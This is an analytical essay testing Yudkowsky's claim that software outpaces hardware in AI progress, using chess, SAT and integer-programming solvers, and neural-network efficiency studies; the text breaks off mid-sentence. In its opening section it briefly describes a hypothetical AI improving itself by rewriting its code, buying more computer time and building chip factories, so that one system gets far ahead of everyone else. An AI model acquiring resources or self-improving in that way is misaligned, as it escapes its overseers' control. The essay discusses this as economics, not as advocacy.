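# Hardware and software in AI progress, and when a computer is too weak for better algorithms to pay

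## The claim, where it comes from and the terms it uses

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes broadly from hardware, meaning more or faster machinery to run a program on, and software, meaning changes to the program that let it achieve more on the same machinery. People who study AI disagree about how much each has contributed, and forecasts depend on the answer. Chip prices and computing budgets are a fair guide to what AI will soon be able to do only if most progress comes from hardware. If most of it comes from software, a small group with ordinary computers could make a large advance.

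Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that in AI it is "usual for hardware improvements to contribute lower gains than software ...". The text is a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, and the claim takes up only a few lines of section 3.1, on the returns to a larger brain. He considered hardware critical even so, because on a sufficiently weak computer the first algorithms (the step-by-step procedures that a program follows) can perform so badly that "it doesn't pay incrementally to improve them". He applied the claim to evolution as well, where hominid brains grew "by a mere factor of four over five million years", so software seems to account for most of the improvement there too. By hominids he meant humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, which biologists now call hominins.

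Each of these three assertions could be true without the others. The claim that software usually adds more than hardware is a generalisation about the history of AI, which can be checked field by field. The claim that a weak enough computer stops step-by-step improvement is about a mechanism, and it could hold even if hardware had contributed more in every field so far. The two are compatible because Yudkowsky thinks that hardware and algorithms each raise the return on improving the other, so hardware can earn a small share of the credit and still be indispensable. The third assertion, that hominid brains grew four-fold, is loose evidence. He observes elsewhere that humans get more than four times the real-world return on their intelligence that chimpanzees get, which fits the idea that better wiring accounts for most of the gain, but that return has no agreed unit.

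He made this claim tentatively. He opened the passage by calling increased size a kind of investment "about which I think I know relatively little", and he cited no measurements in it. He also didn't specify whether he meant lower gains per year, per dollar or per hour of research, and software could be ahead on one of these measures but behind on another.

### The question behind the passage

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any human could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, in what he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky asked what returns an investment in thinking brings, and whether the thinker can reinvest them in thinking still better. He compared the problem to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, where k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below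 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first man-made critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its neutron level every two minutes. For minds, a k below 1 would mean that self-improvement dies out, a k slightly above 1 would give something like ordinary economic growth, and a k well above 1 would let one system quickly get far ahead of everyone else. Whether the gains come from hardware or software matters because a program that improves by rewriting its own code can reinvest the gain at once, while a program that needs a new kind of chip has to wait for a factory to make it.

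Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky had argued about this since 2008, first on a shared blog and then in a live debate in 2011. Hanson expects growth to spread through a whole economy of machine minds. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. They disagreed mainly about the size of the insights into thinking that nobody has found yet. After the 2011 debate Hanson wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture, meaning the basic design of a thinking system, deserves only small credit. Yudkowsky's rough ranking in the 2013 report instead puts better-designed minds first, larger or faster minds second, and more minds last. The two sides disagree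 less about weak computers. A post on Hanson's blog, *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, raises the possibility that programmers already knew of better algorithms that could not work on smaller machines.

### The terms

Hardware means the physical means of computation: faster or cheaper chips, more chips, or, in an animal, a larger brain. Software means everything that changes what a fixed amount of hardware achieves, including algorithms, training data, training methods and, in an animal, the way the brain is wired. In a bakery, the ovens would be hardware, and the recipes and the quality of the flour would be software. This wide definition follows common practice. *AI software progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, also counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. The two sides of the old debate therefore don't correspond exactly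 to hardware and software. Hanson expected future machines to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", and on this definition the content is software.

Two units used to measure computation are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a single multiplication. FLOPs measure the amount of work done, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, as kilometres per hour do for a car. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs that developers use to train a model, whether one fast machine performs them all or several slower ones share them.

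To compare software with hardware one needs an exchange rate between them, and researchers use the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the simplest case, in which an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of 2. A recipe that bakes the same loaf in half the oven time is an improvement of that size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, state it more generally. Let the old algorithm reach some level of performance with compute C, and let the new algorithm reach the same level with compute

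C / f(C).

Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at C. They use "algorithm" broadly to include the model's architecture, the training recipe, and how a developer splits compute between a larger model and more data.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain. Three ovens with the quicker recipe bake as much bread as six with the old one, so the bakery has six effective ovens.

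An improvement is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C. A figure measured on a large computer can then be misleading about a small one, because the same improvement may help a lot at large scale and not at all at small scale. If f(C) is the same at every C, one figure describes the improvement everywhere. To find out how performance changes with scale, researchers use measurements to fit a scaling law, a formula that gives a model's error as a function of its training compute, its size or its data.

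In economics, the marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay fixed. For example, a second cook helps a lot in a small kitchen, but a sixth gets in the way. The break-even point is the amount of hardware below which one more small software improvement costs more than it returns. Similarly, a tune-up that saves 2% of fuel pays for itself if the owner drives a taxi, but may never do so if the owner drives only on Sundays.

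Two terms concern evidence. A swap test runs an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old machine, to see whether hardware or software did more for progress. The selection coefficient, s, is the relative reproductive advantage that a mutation gives its carriers. If rabbits with some mutation leave 103 young for every 100 that other rabbits leave, s is 0.03.

### Three kinds of hardware gain

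"Better hardware" can mean better chips, more chips bought with more money, or bigger brains. The claim about software can be true in one of these senses and false in another, as recent figures show.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Over a partly different period, the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown five-fold a year, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 3.5 gives about 5.2, close to the growth in compute, so on a logarithmic scale roughly three quarters of that growth came from spending more and one quarter from getting more compute per dollar.

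Estimates of the software gain fall between these figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, quotes three of them. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about four times a year in 2025, and an analysis of the prices of openly available models arrived at about three. These estimates agree less than they seem to, because a saving in training is not the same as a fall in the price of using a model. Taken at face value, though, a software gain of three or four times a year is much larger than the gain from better chips, about equal to the gain from extra spending, and smaller than the five-fold growth in total compute. Yudkowsky's generalisation therefore holds only if "hardware" means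 the chip rather than all the computation that a developer pays for.

Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction for a different purpose. He thought an AI trying to improve itself would start with its own code, because an investment that returns 1.001-fold in an hour is far better than one that returns 100-fold in a year, provided the returns can be reinvested. (Compounded hourly, the first returns more than 6,000-fold in a year.) The AI would next buy more time on existing computers, and it would build chip factories last because that is slow. So even in his account, "hardware" covers both an investment that takes years and one that takes hours.

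A species gets larger brains only as mutations spread over many generations, and larger brains need more food. Hominid brains grew about four-fold in five million years, while the compute used for frontier training now grows by more than that in a single year. Brain volume is also a poor stand-in for FLOP per second, because it leaves out how the neurons connect and how often they fire. In announcing the report, Yudkowsky warned against reading the fossil record as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size. He took the growth as evidence that the reproductive benefit of a larger brain had been rising, "presumably due to improved brain wiring algorithms". The four-fold figure therefore bounds how much hardware hominids added, but it doesn't show what a brain four times larger would have achieved with the old wiring.

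### The ten-year comparison

In Section 2.1 of the 2013 report, Yudkowsky gives a testable version of the claim. He wrote that in any computer-based field where abilities are visibly improving, you are usually better off with "modern algorithms and a computer from ten years earlier" than with a modern computer and algorithms from ten years earlier. He called this definitely true of computer chess, even though the enthusiasts who write chess programs put in little effort compared with what Intel spends on better chips.

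This is much more precise than "lower gains". It compares ten years of hardware progress with ten years of software progress, and it describes a swap test that someone with an old computer and an archive of old programs can run. Because he says "usually", a single field where hardware wins would not refute him, so the test needs to cover a fair range of fields. The test also compares one computer with another, so it measures the effect of better chips, and we can learn little from it about a developer who buys a hundred thousand of them.

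Neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, complicate the ten-year comparison because training one takes vastly more computation than using it once. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the web forum LessWrong that looks back at the debate, argues that Hanson was closer to the truth about compute because modern networks took off when researchers could make them far bigger. One reader objected in the comments, and thought that sending later research papers back to 2008 without modern AI chips would have got people further than sending the chips without the papers. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a trained language model, and someone replied that being unable to train one is a significant handicap. Both remarks are fair, so the comparison has to specify whether "modern algorithms" includes the trained model or only the method. If the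 model is included, the old computer starts with the product of training compute that it could never have supplied; otherwise, it has to do the training as well.

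## Old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

There are four ways to pair an old and a new program with an old and a new machine. Suppose that someone tries all four and counts how many problems each pair solves in an hour. These numbers are invented:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1 | 10 |
| New program | 5 | 200 |

The new pair solves 200 times as many problems as the old pair. How much of that is due to hardware depends on which change one counts first. If the new machine comes first, it raises the score from 1 to 10, and the new program then raises it from 10 to 200. Hardware gets a factor of 10 and software a factor of 20. If the new program comes first, the score goes from 1 to 5 and then from 5 to 200, so hardware gets a factor of 40 and software only 5. Logarithms turn these factors into shares, because they turn multiplication into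 addition:

Hardware first: log 10 / log 200 = 43%

Hardware second: log 40 / log 200 = 70%

Both answers are correct. If hardware and software worked independently, the new program on the new machine would score 10 × 5 = 50. It scores 200, and the extra factor of 4 appears only once both changes are made, so whichever comes second gets all the credit for it. The split is ambiguous whenever improving one input increases the gain from improving the other, as Yudkowsky thinks is the case for hardware and algorithms.

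The usual compromise is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what several people earn together. It averages each contributor's gain over every order in which they could have joined. Here hardware gets the average of 43% and 70%, which is 57%, and software gets the other 43%. With two contributors, the rule splits the joint gain, here the extra factor of 4, in half. That is a reasonable convention, but the four scores don't show that half of that gain belongs to the machine.

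The ten-year comparison from the 2013 report avoids part of this problem. Set the old pair's score to 1, and call the old program's score on the new machine a, the new program's score on the old machine b, and the new pair's score T. Then hardware's Shapley share is

1/2 + (log a − log b) / (2 log T).

Hardware therefore gets more than half the credit in a Shapley split exactly when a is larger than b. A swap test compares the same two numbers, so the two methods always agree on whether hardware or software contributed more, and T affects only the margin. The answer can still change with the choice of problems and their difficulty, as it does in chess.

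### Chess

Chess players and chess programs (engines) have ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64% and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997, had a rating of about 2850. Engines work by examining positions, called nodes, so running an engine on a slower machine amounts to allowing it fewer nodes per move.

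In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke tested how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine from 2016, would play on older hardware. Stockfish played 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and against older engines to calibrate the ratings. It played at Kasparov's level when slowed to about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994. Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to reach that level. Stockfish's advantage over the engines of that time was a little more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, but it was smaller on the even slower 386 machines.

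In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeated the work using the speeds Stockfish 8 reached on old processors instead of general speed ratings. This moved the date when Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary engines of the time reached that level on home computers only in about 2006. So a 2016 program on a 1997 machine was about as good as a 2006 program on a 2006 machine, which means that ten years of software progress made up for nine years of hardware progress. The two therefore contributed about equally, but this is only approximate because the speeds for machines from before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few.

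The answer changes at other levels of play, because faster chips add many points to an engine on a very slow machine and very few to one that is already fast. In the same experiment, Stockfish 8 started at 3302 points with 17.5 million nodes per move. The first four halvings of that number lowered its rating by 97 points in total. The last four, which took the engine down to about 4,300 nodes per move, lowered it by 899.

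Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that programmers write chess engines for the computers of their own day, so part of what looks like better software may be software that suits bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate the two. In one match, the old engine would run on its own machine, and experimenters would measure how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine would run on its own machine, and they would measure how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. As an illustration, he supposed that the new engine might need 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Better software would then account for a factor of 100, and adaptation to bigger computers for another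 factor of 100.

The second match was hard to arrange. Christiano had suggested Fritz, the engine that won the 1995 computer championship, and hippke wanted a version from 1997. But versions of Fritz from before 2001 don't work with the standard testing tools, as hippke explained in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). hippke instead used Rebel 6.0, from a line of engines that had been among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. On a modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. This result doesn't measure the gap between them, since a player who never scores could be 1,000 rating points behind or 2,000.

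The comparison worked better over a shorter period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, while good home computers had become only about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. The eightfold faster machine closed 30% or 50% of the Elo gap, depending on the rating list used to measure it, so hippke credited algorithms with 50–70% of the progress. The test covered only games of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12, so the software share includes any gain from a network that a developer had to train first.

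Albert Silver, an editor at the chess software company ChessBase, had heard two strong players argue that engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers were faster. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) matched the new engine of that name, running on a 2013 smartphone, against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine from 2006, running on a modern desktop. When both machines ran Komodo, the phone took about 50 times as long to search to the same depth. In the match, Komodo on the phone won four games, drew two and lost none.

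This was a harder test for the new software than the ten-year comparison requires, since a factor of 50 is several times the gain that hippke measured over eight years. But there were few games, and if the two sides had been equally strong, Komodo would still have had a one in sixteen chance of winning all four decisive ones. ChessBase also sells Komodo, and the 2006 program may not have made good use of a processor that came out years later. One reader reported a similar result, with Stockfish 5 on an iPhone 5s winning almost every game against Deep Fritz 10.1 on a 16-core workstation.

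Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though it is limited. In *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1* (2025), a chess.com user gave version 1.9.1 two hours for a game and version 17.1 one minute. The old version lost despite having 120 times as much time. Stockfish's developers say version 17 produces analysis of about the same quality as version 14 at least six times as fast. That is their own figure, and it comes from modern machines.

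Engines built around large neural networks do worse on slow machines. In the 2020 runs, Leela Chess Zero reached about 3000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with about half the compute. Leela's rating also fell faster as the machine slowed down, and some old machines couldn't have run its network at all. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that the Go engine KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, a level older programs can't reach on large clusters. The reader credited this to new hardware, because nobody could have trained such networks on ordinary processors from 20 years ago. Whether KataGo's advantage comes from software depends on whether its trained network counts as software.

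With the small network in current versions of Stockfish, memory seems to be a tighter limit than speed. The test in *can phone beat magnus carlsen at chess* (2025) suggests that Stockfish 17.1 becomes superhuman at around 100 nodes per second, and a 386 might manage 350. A 286 might just reach 100, but its memory is far too small for the network. The forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* describes the same obstacle. It puts Stockfish 11, which has no network, at 2900 to 2950 points on a 75 MHz Pentium. Version 12's network would have fitted on a 486's hard disk, but not in its 4 to 8 megabytes of memory. A program that doesn't fit in memory scores zero on the old machine, however good it is. But these machines are at least 30 years old, and a ten-year gap rarely has such a drastic effect.

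### Solvers

A SAT solver looks for values of yes-or-no variables that meet every condition on a list, or proves that no such values exist. Seating guests at two tables when some must sit together and others apart is a small SAT problem. Engineers use SAT solvers to check the designs of chips and programs.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both old and new solvers on both old and new computers, which very few studies have done. They used a 1999 Pentium III and a server from 2019, with three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems they solved. "Best of three" is the number of problems solved by at least one of the three solvers.

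| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, best of three | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, best of three | 124 | 198 |

On average, new software on the old machine solves 94 problems, and old software on the new machine solves 80. For the best of three, both combinations solve 124. The order in which the two improvements are added matters much more than either margin. Using the averages, hardware accounts for 20% of the gain in problems solved if it is added first and 70% if it is added second, and averaging the two orders gives it a Shapley share of 45%. For the best of three, the shares are 33% and 67%, and the Shapley share is half. Fichte and colleagues fairly concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, though the lead is slight.

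They also had to choose problems that would fit in an old machine's memory, so they left out the enormous ones from recent competitions. Those problems would have counted against new software on the old machine, but the old solvers would probably have failed on them too, even on the new machine, so it is hard to say which side the choice favoured.

Some solvers gain much more from new hardware than others. Twenty years of hardware progress raised the number of problems solved by the solver siege from 37 to 93, but by Grasp only from 73 to 76. The winner of a 2019 solver competition came first on the new machine. On the old one, it came last of the three new solvers, solving 77 problems while a 2016 solver solved 106. Fichte and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but suspected that the 2019 winner's developers had tuned it for modern hardware, which is the kind of adaptation Christiano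 had in mind.

They also tried solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to represent different periods. One uses an older search method and can run with or without a preprocessor, which simplifies the problem before the search starts. On the 1999 machine, it solved 6 problems without the preprocessor and 4 with it. On the 2019 machine, it solved 4 without and 45 with. Someone with only the 1999 machine would have had no reason to keep the preprocessor. This is one program and one set of problems, but it is a measured example of what Yudkowsky said about weak computers.

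Linear programming has a longer commercial history. A linear program is the problem of finding the cheapest or most profitable plan under proportional constraints, such as how much of each crop to plant with limited land and water. In a mixed integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to buy, which makes the problem much harder because the solver has to search through combinations.

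In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the best commercial solvers from the start and end of that period. To measure the speedup from hardware, they ran the same code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. The average time on 16 network problems fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, a factor of about 20, according to slides by Koch and colleagues. To measure the speedup from software, they ran old and new solvers on the modern machine. The new solvers were about nine times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed integer programs. Multiplying these by the hardware speedup gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000.

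The factor of 50 leaves out problems that no old solver could finish within a day, even on the modern machine. These made up 149 of the 240 mixed integer problems in the newest test collection, and the new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve them. A faster machine would have helped the old solvers little. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times faster would have let them solve about 14 more within two hours. Koch and colleagues refused to combine the solved and unsolved problems into one figure, because they could get any speed-up between 37 and 8,125 by changing the time limit and the penalty for failure. They also warned that developers had tuned the newer solvers on these test collections, which exaggerates the progress.

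Only three of the four combinations of solver and machine are available, because the new 64-bit solvers won't run on the old 32-bit machine. The comparison therefore counts the hardware gain first and includes any gain that requires both the new solvers and the new machine in software's share. The new solvers could also use eight processor threads, while most of the old ones could use only one. For mixed integer programs, the new solvers on the old machine would still beat the old solvers on the new one unless the new machine makes the new solvers more than 50 times faster. It made the old solvers 20 times faster, and some new solvers might gain more than 50 times by using eight cores, so software probably wins on speed, though this isn't certain. For linear programs, the threshold is only nine times. Hardware almost certainly wins there, because even the old solvers ran 20 times faster on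 the new machine.

Earlier studies had found that hardware and algorithms contributed equally to progress on linear programs. Koch and colleagues quote Robert Bixby, who helped create two of the leading solvers, as saying that machines and algorithms each brought a thousandfold gain between 1987 and about 2001. People in the field often repeat such figures. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that one series, covering 21 years, came from the chief executive of the solver company Gurobi, who had an incentive to show large gains. It adds that the time limit in those tests made the older solvers look better than they were, which biased the results in the other direction.

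Solvers have continued to improve since 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that algorithms and hardware together have made mixed integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Solvers have begun to use graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple operations at once, for linear programs. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers did so in 2020. A GPU doesn't speed up a solver that can't use it, so almost all of its contribution belongs to the joint gain from new hardware and new software.

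### Other fields

By 2010 many people believed that software had contributed more to progress than hardware. In a report that year, quoted in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, the US president's science advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Anders Sandberg wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, that software often seems to allow bigger jumps in AI performance than hardware does. His reason was that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent.

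The broadest check from that period is less favourable to software, although it came from Yudkowsky's own institute in the year of his report. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records for SAT solving, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. She found that algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much as hardware. Chess engines gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, about half of that from hardware, and Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year with a similar split. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year while computing power grew ten-thousandfold over two decades, and she couldn't tell how much of the progress was due to hardware.

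Software contributed much more in some individual cases. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up one kind of simulation of magnetic materials about a thousandfold, and better algorithms sped it up a further ten-millionfold. But that figure comes from a report arguing for more support for such simulations, and Grace warned that people tend to write about the algorithms that improved fastest.

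Her method has its own weakness, because she mostly estimated the software gain by subtracting hardware's contribution from total progress, and that contribution depends on which program one measures. She recommended running historical programs on modern machines, as Fichte and Koch later did. Her competition data also hint at adaptation, with developers improving their solvers on hard problems and losing a little time on easy ones. Between one SAT competition and the next, two years later, types of random problem that had taken less than a second took 57% longer on average, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds needed only 12% of the earlier time. These figures are for the easier problems within each type.

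*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) gives hardware more credit, attributing 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. It also finds that steady improvement in these fields takes exponentially growing computing power, which is consistent with chess ratings flattening out on fast machines. These shares come from historical records, not swap tests. The effects of computers and programs are hard to separate in such records when both improve over the same decades, so the percentages deserve less weight than the results of a direct test. Still, they are a reason to doubt that chess and integer programming are typical.

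Two tests from 2026 show large gains from fitting a program to its machine. *Minimal Absent Words Ten Years Later* (2026) covers programs that find strings of DNA letters that don't occur in a genome although every shorter piece of them does. Ten years of improvements in laptops made unchanged programs only two to seven times faster. A new program on a 2021 laptop ran 1,277 times faster than the 2015 software on a 2015 laptop, and 49 times faster than an earlier program on the same 2021 laptop. The 49-fold gain came from two changes. The new program keeps an index that takes a lot of memory only for the 5–7% of DNA letters that lie in long repeats, and it sorts the rest on the GPU, which the earlier programs did not use. The study did not measure the effects of the two changes separately, so even if the whole gain is counted as software progress, an unknown part of it depends on having a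 GPU. Algorithms that were better only in theory, in how their running time grows with the size of the genome, helped less than one might expect.

*The First OpenFOAM HPC Challenge (OHC-1)* (2026) compared 237 runs by 12 organisations of a standard simulation of air flowing around a car. In one part of the contest, participants ran the same software on 25 processor models, and in the other they could change the solver and how it divides the work. Improved software on older processors could beat standard software on newer ones. This result favours software in a swap test, although the processors were not ten years apart.

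### Where the ten-year comparison holds

The comparison holds for chess in roughly the period Yudkowsky was writing about and the years after. In 2014, new engines beat old ones despite running on much slower hardware, and by 2021 eight years of software progress were equivalent to four times as much compute as eight years of hardware progress. The comparison probably holds for mixed integer programming too. If progress was steady over the two decades that Koch and colleagues studied, ten years of better hardware made solvers about 4.5 times faster and ten years of better software made them about 7 times faster, not counting the problems that only new solvers can finish.

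Software and hardware have contributed about equally to progress in SAT solving, with software slightly ahead. The same is true of chess at the level of a human world champion, where ten years of better programs made up for about nine years of better chips. In several other fields, according to Grace's survey, hardware's contribution ranges from equal to software's to moderately larger.

In linear programming, ten years of better software made solvers about 3 times faster and better hardware made them 4.5 times faster, so the old program on the new machine wins. The new program also loses when it needs memory or a kind of chip that the old machine lacks. Yudkowsky's "usually" is therefore too strong for the fields that people have tested. A new program on an old machine tends to win where extra speed no longer helps the old program much, as with fast chess engines and hard integer programming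 problems, and to lose where it still does.

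## Hardware, algorithms and data in neural networks since 2012

Swap tests are rare for neural networks because of the training they require. Few people would pay to train an obsolete design at today's scale, and a ten-year-old machine would take far too long to train a modern one. Researchers therefore mostly estimate the gain from software in two ways, both of which use records of networks that others have already trained.

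One way to measure software progress is to track how much training compute a network needs each year to reach a given score on some test. If the requirement halves every year, software has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 a year. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It assumes that a score means the same thing for an old network as for a new one, and it needs several networks with similar scores and known training compute. Often there are only a handful, which can make the estimate unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

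The estimated rate of software progress also depends on the score that programs are required to reach. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu encountered this in 2022, when they studied programs that recognise objects in photographs. According to Epoch AI's summary of their work, an easy score makes software look unimportant, because old networks could have reached it with a bit more compute. A hard score makes software look responsible for nearly all the progress, because old networks might never have reached it with any realistic amount of compute. The two estimates can differ by a factor of about ten.

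The other way is to fit one formula to many published networks at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from this scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the network's error in predicting the next word of a text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no network could avoid, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. To account for software, the paper multiplies N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, as if each year's networks were larger and trained on more text than they really were. If a 2022 network has a lower error than expected from its size and training data, the difference counts as software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress,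 as the growth left after accounting for capital and labour.

Fitting a formula uses many more networks than tracking one score, but it needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that software improves at a steady rate, is equally good in every laboratory at any given date, and helps small and large networks by the same factor. Laboratories clearly differ, and Gundlach and colleagues have evidence that some of the most important improvements help large networks much more.

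### Estimates up to 2023

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI counted the FLOPs needed to train later networks to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in the field. AlexNet had the right label among its first five guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times fewer FLOPs than AlexNet to reach that score. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

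The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs, and ending its training there would have made the gain 30. Hernandez and Brown still thought that their method understates progress, because it counts only from when a network first reached the score, leaving out whatever made that score possible. They guessed that enlarging an earlier game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Progress was faster in machine translation, where a 2017 network needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 network.

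From 2012 to 2018, the training compute of the largest networks grew 300,000-fold. Better chips account for a factor of about 8 if they followed Moore's law, which leaves a factor of almost 40,000 from using more chips and running them for longer. Software gains up to 2018 came to a factor of 25, which is more than better chips contributed but far less than the extra chips and longer runs did. Hernandez and Brown were unsure whether hardware or software had mattered more overall, because their count leaves out early breakthroughs.

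Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to about a hundred ImageNet networks and estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months, compared with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had found. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it includes the earlier estimate. Using Shapley values, they attributed about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets.

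Epoch AI's halving time for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 networks from 2012 to 2023. The best estimate is 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending that rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. The table compares this gain with hardware growth over the same years, using the paper's figure for total training compute and assuming that chip performance doubled every two years for ten years.

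| Source of growth, 2014–2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better chips | 32 |
| More chips and longer training | about 31,000 |
| All training compute (the two rows above multiplied) | about 1,000,000 |
| Software | about 22,000 |

Gains from software were several hundred times larger than gains from better chips, but smaller than the growth in total compute. Most of that growth came from developers spending more money on chips. As with the recent yearly rates, Yudkowsky's generalisation holds if hardware progress means better chips, but not if it means more total compute.

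The 22,000 figure calls for caution because it extends a fitted rate over ten years, and the paper found no gain of even 10,000 between any two networks in its data. Dividing the credit by Shapley values is less favourable to software, giving it between 5% and 40% of the reduction in error. Software's share was only about 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. The paper estimates that the transformer itself, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was worth a factor of about 7, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 46.

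### The yearly rate now

Published estimates of the current rate are higher than the older ones and disagree more. The central figures in Ho's review for Epoch AI mostly lie between 3 and 20 times a year, with error ranges stretching from 1.1 to 300. His best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the truth is between 2 and 50. This is higher than most estimates partly because he tried to include post-training, the further training that a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers use post-training to teach models to reason at length before answering. Ho and a colleague had estimated that the early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10 on some science and mathematics tests, but developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training to establish a trend.

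Others are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at 2 to 6 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses yearly factors of 3 for algorithms, 1.5 for better chips and 2.5 for larger investment, which multiply to about 11.

The strength of the claim depends on which of these figures is right. Training compute has grown five-fold a year, or about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Software progress of 3 times a year is well below that rate, while 10 times a year exceeds it, even though the growth in compute includes growth from higher spending. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year, which is slower than even the low end of Ho's range.

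Ho found some direct support for a rate of several times a year by comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge. He estimated a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from how scores on that test rise with compute. Developers may have prepared newer models for popular tests, which would make the gain look larger than it is, but Ho thinks this calls for only a small correction.

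A more serious problem is that a formula with one level of software for everyone can misread the data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked through a simplified case in which only the amount of data matters:

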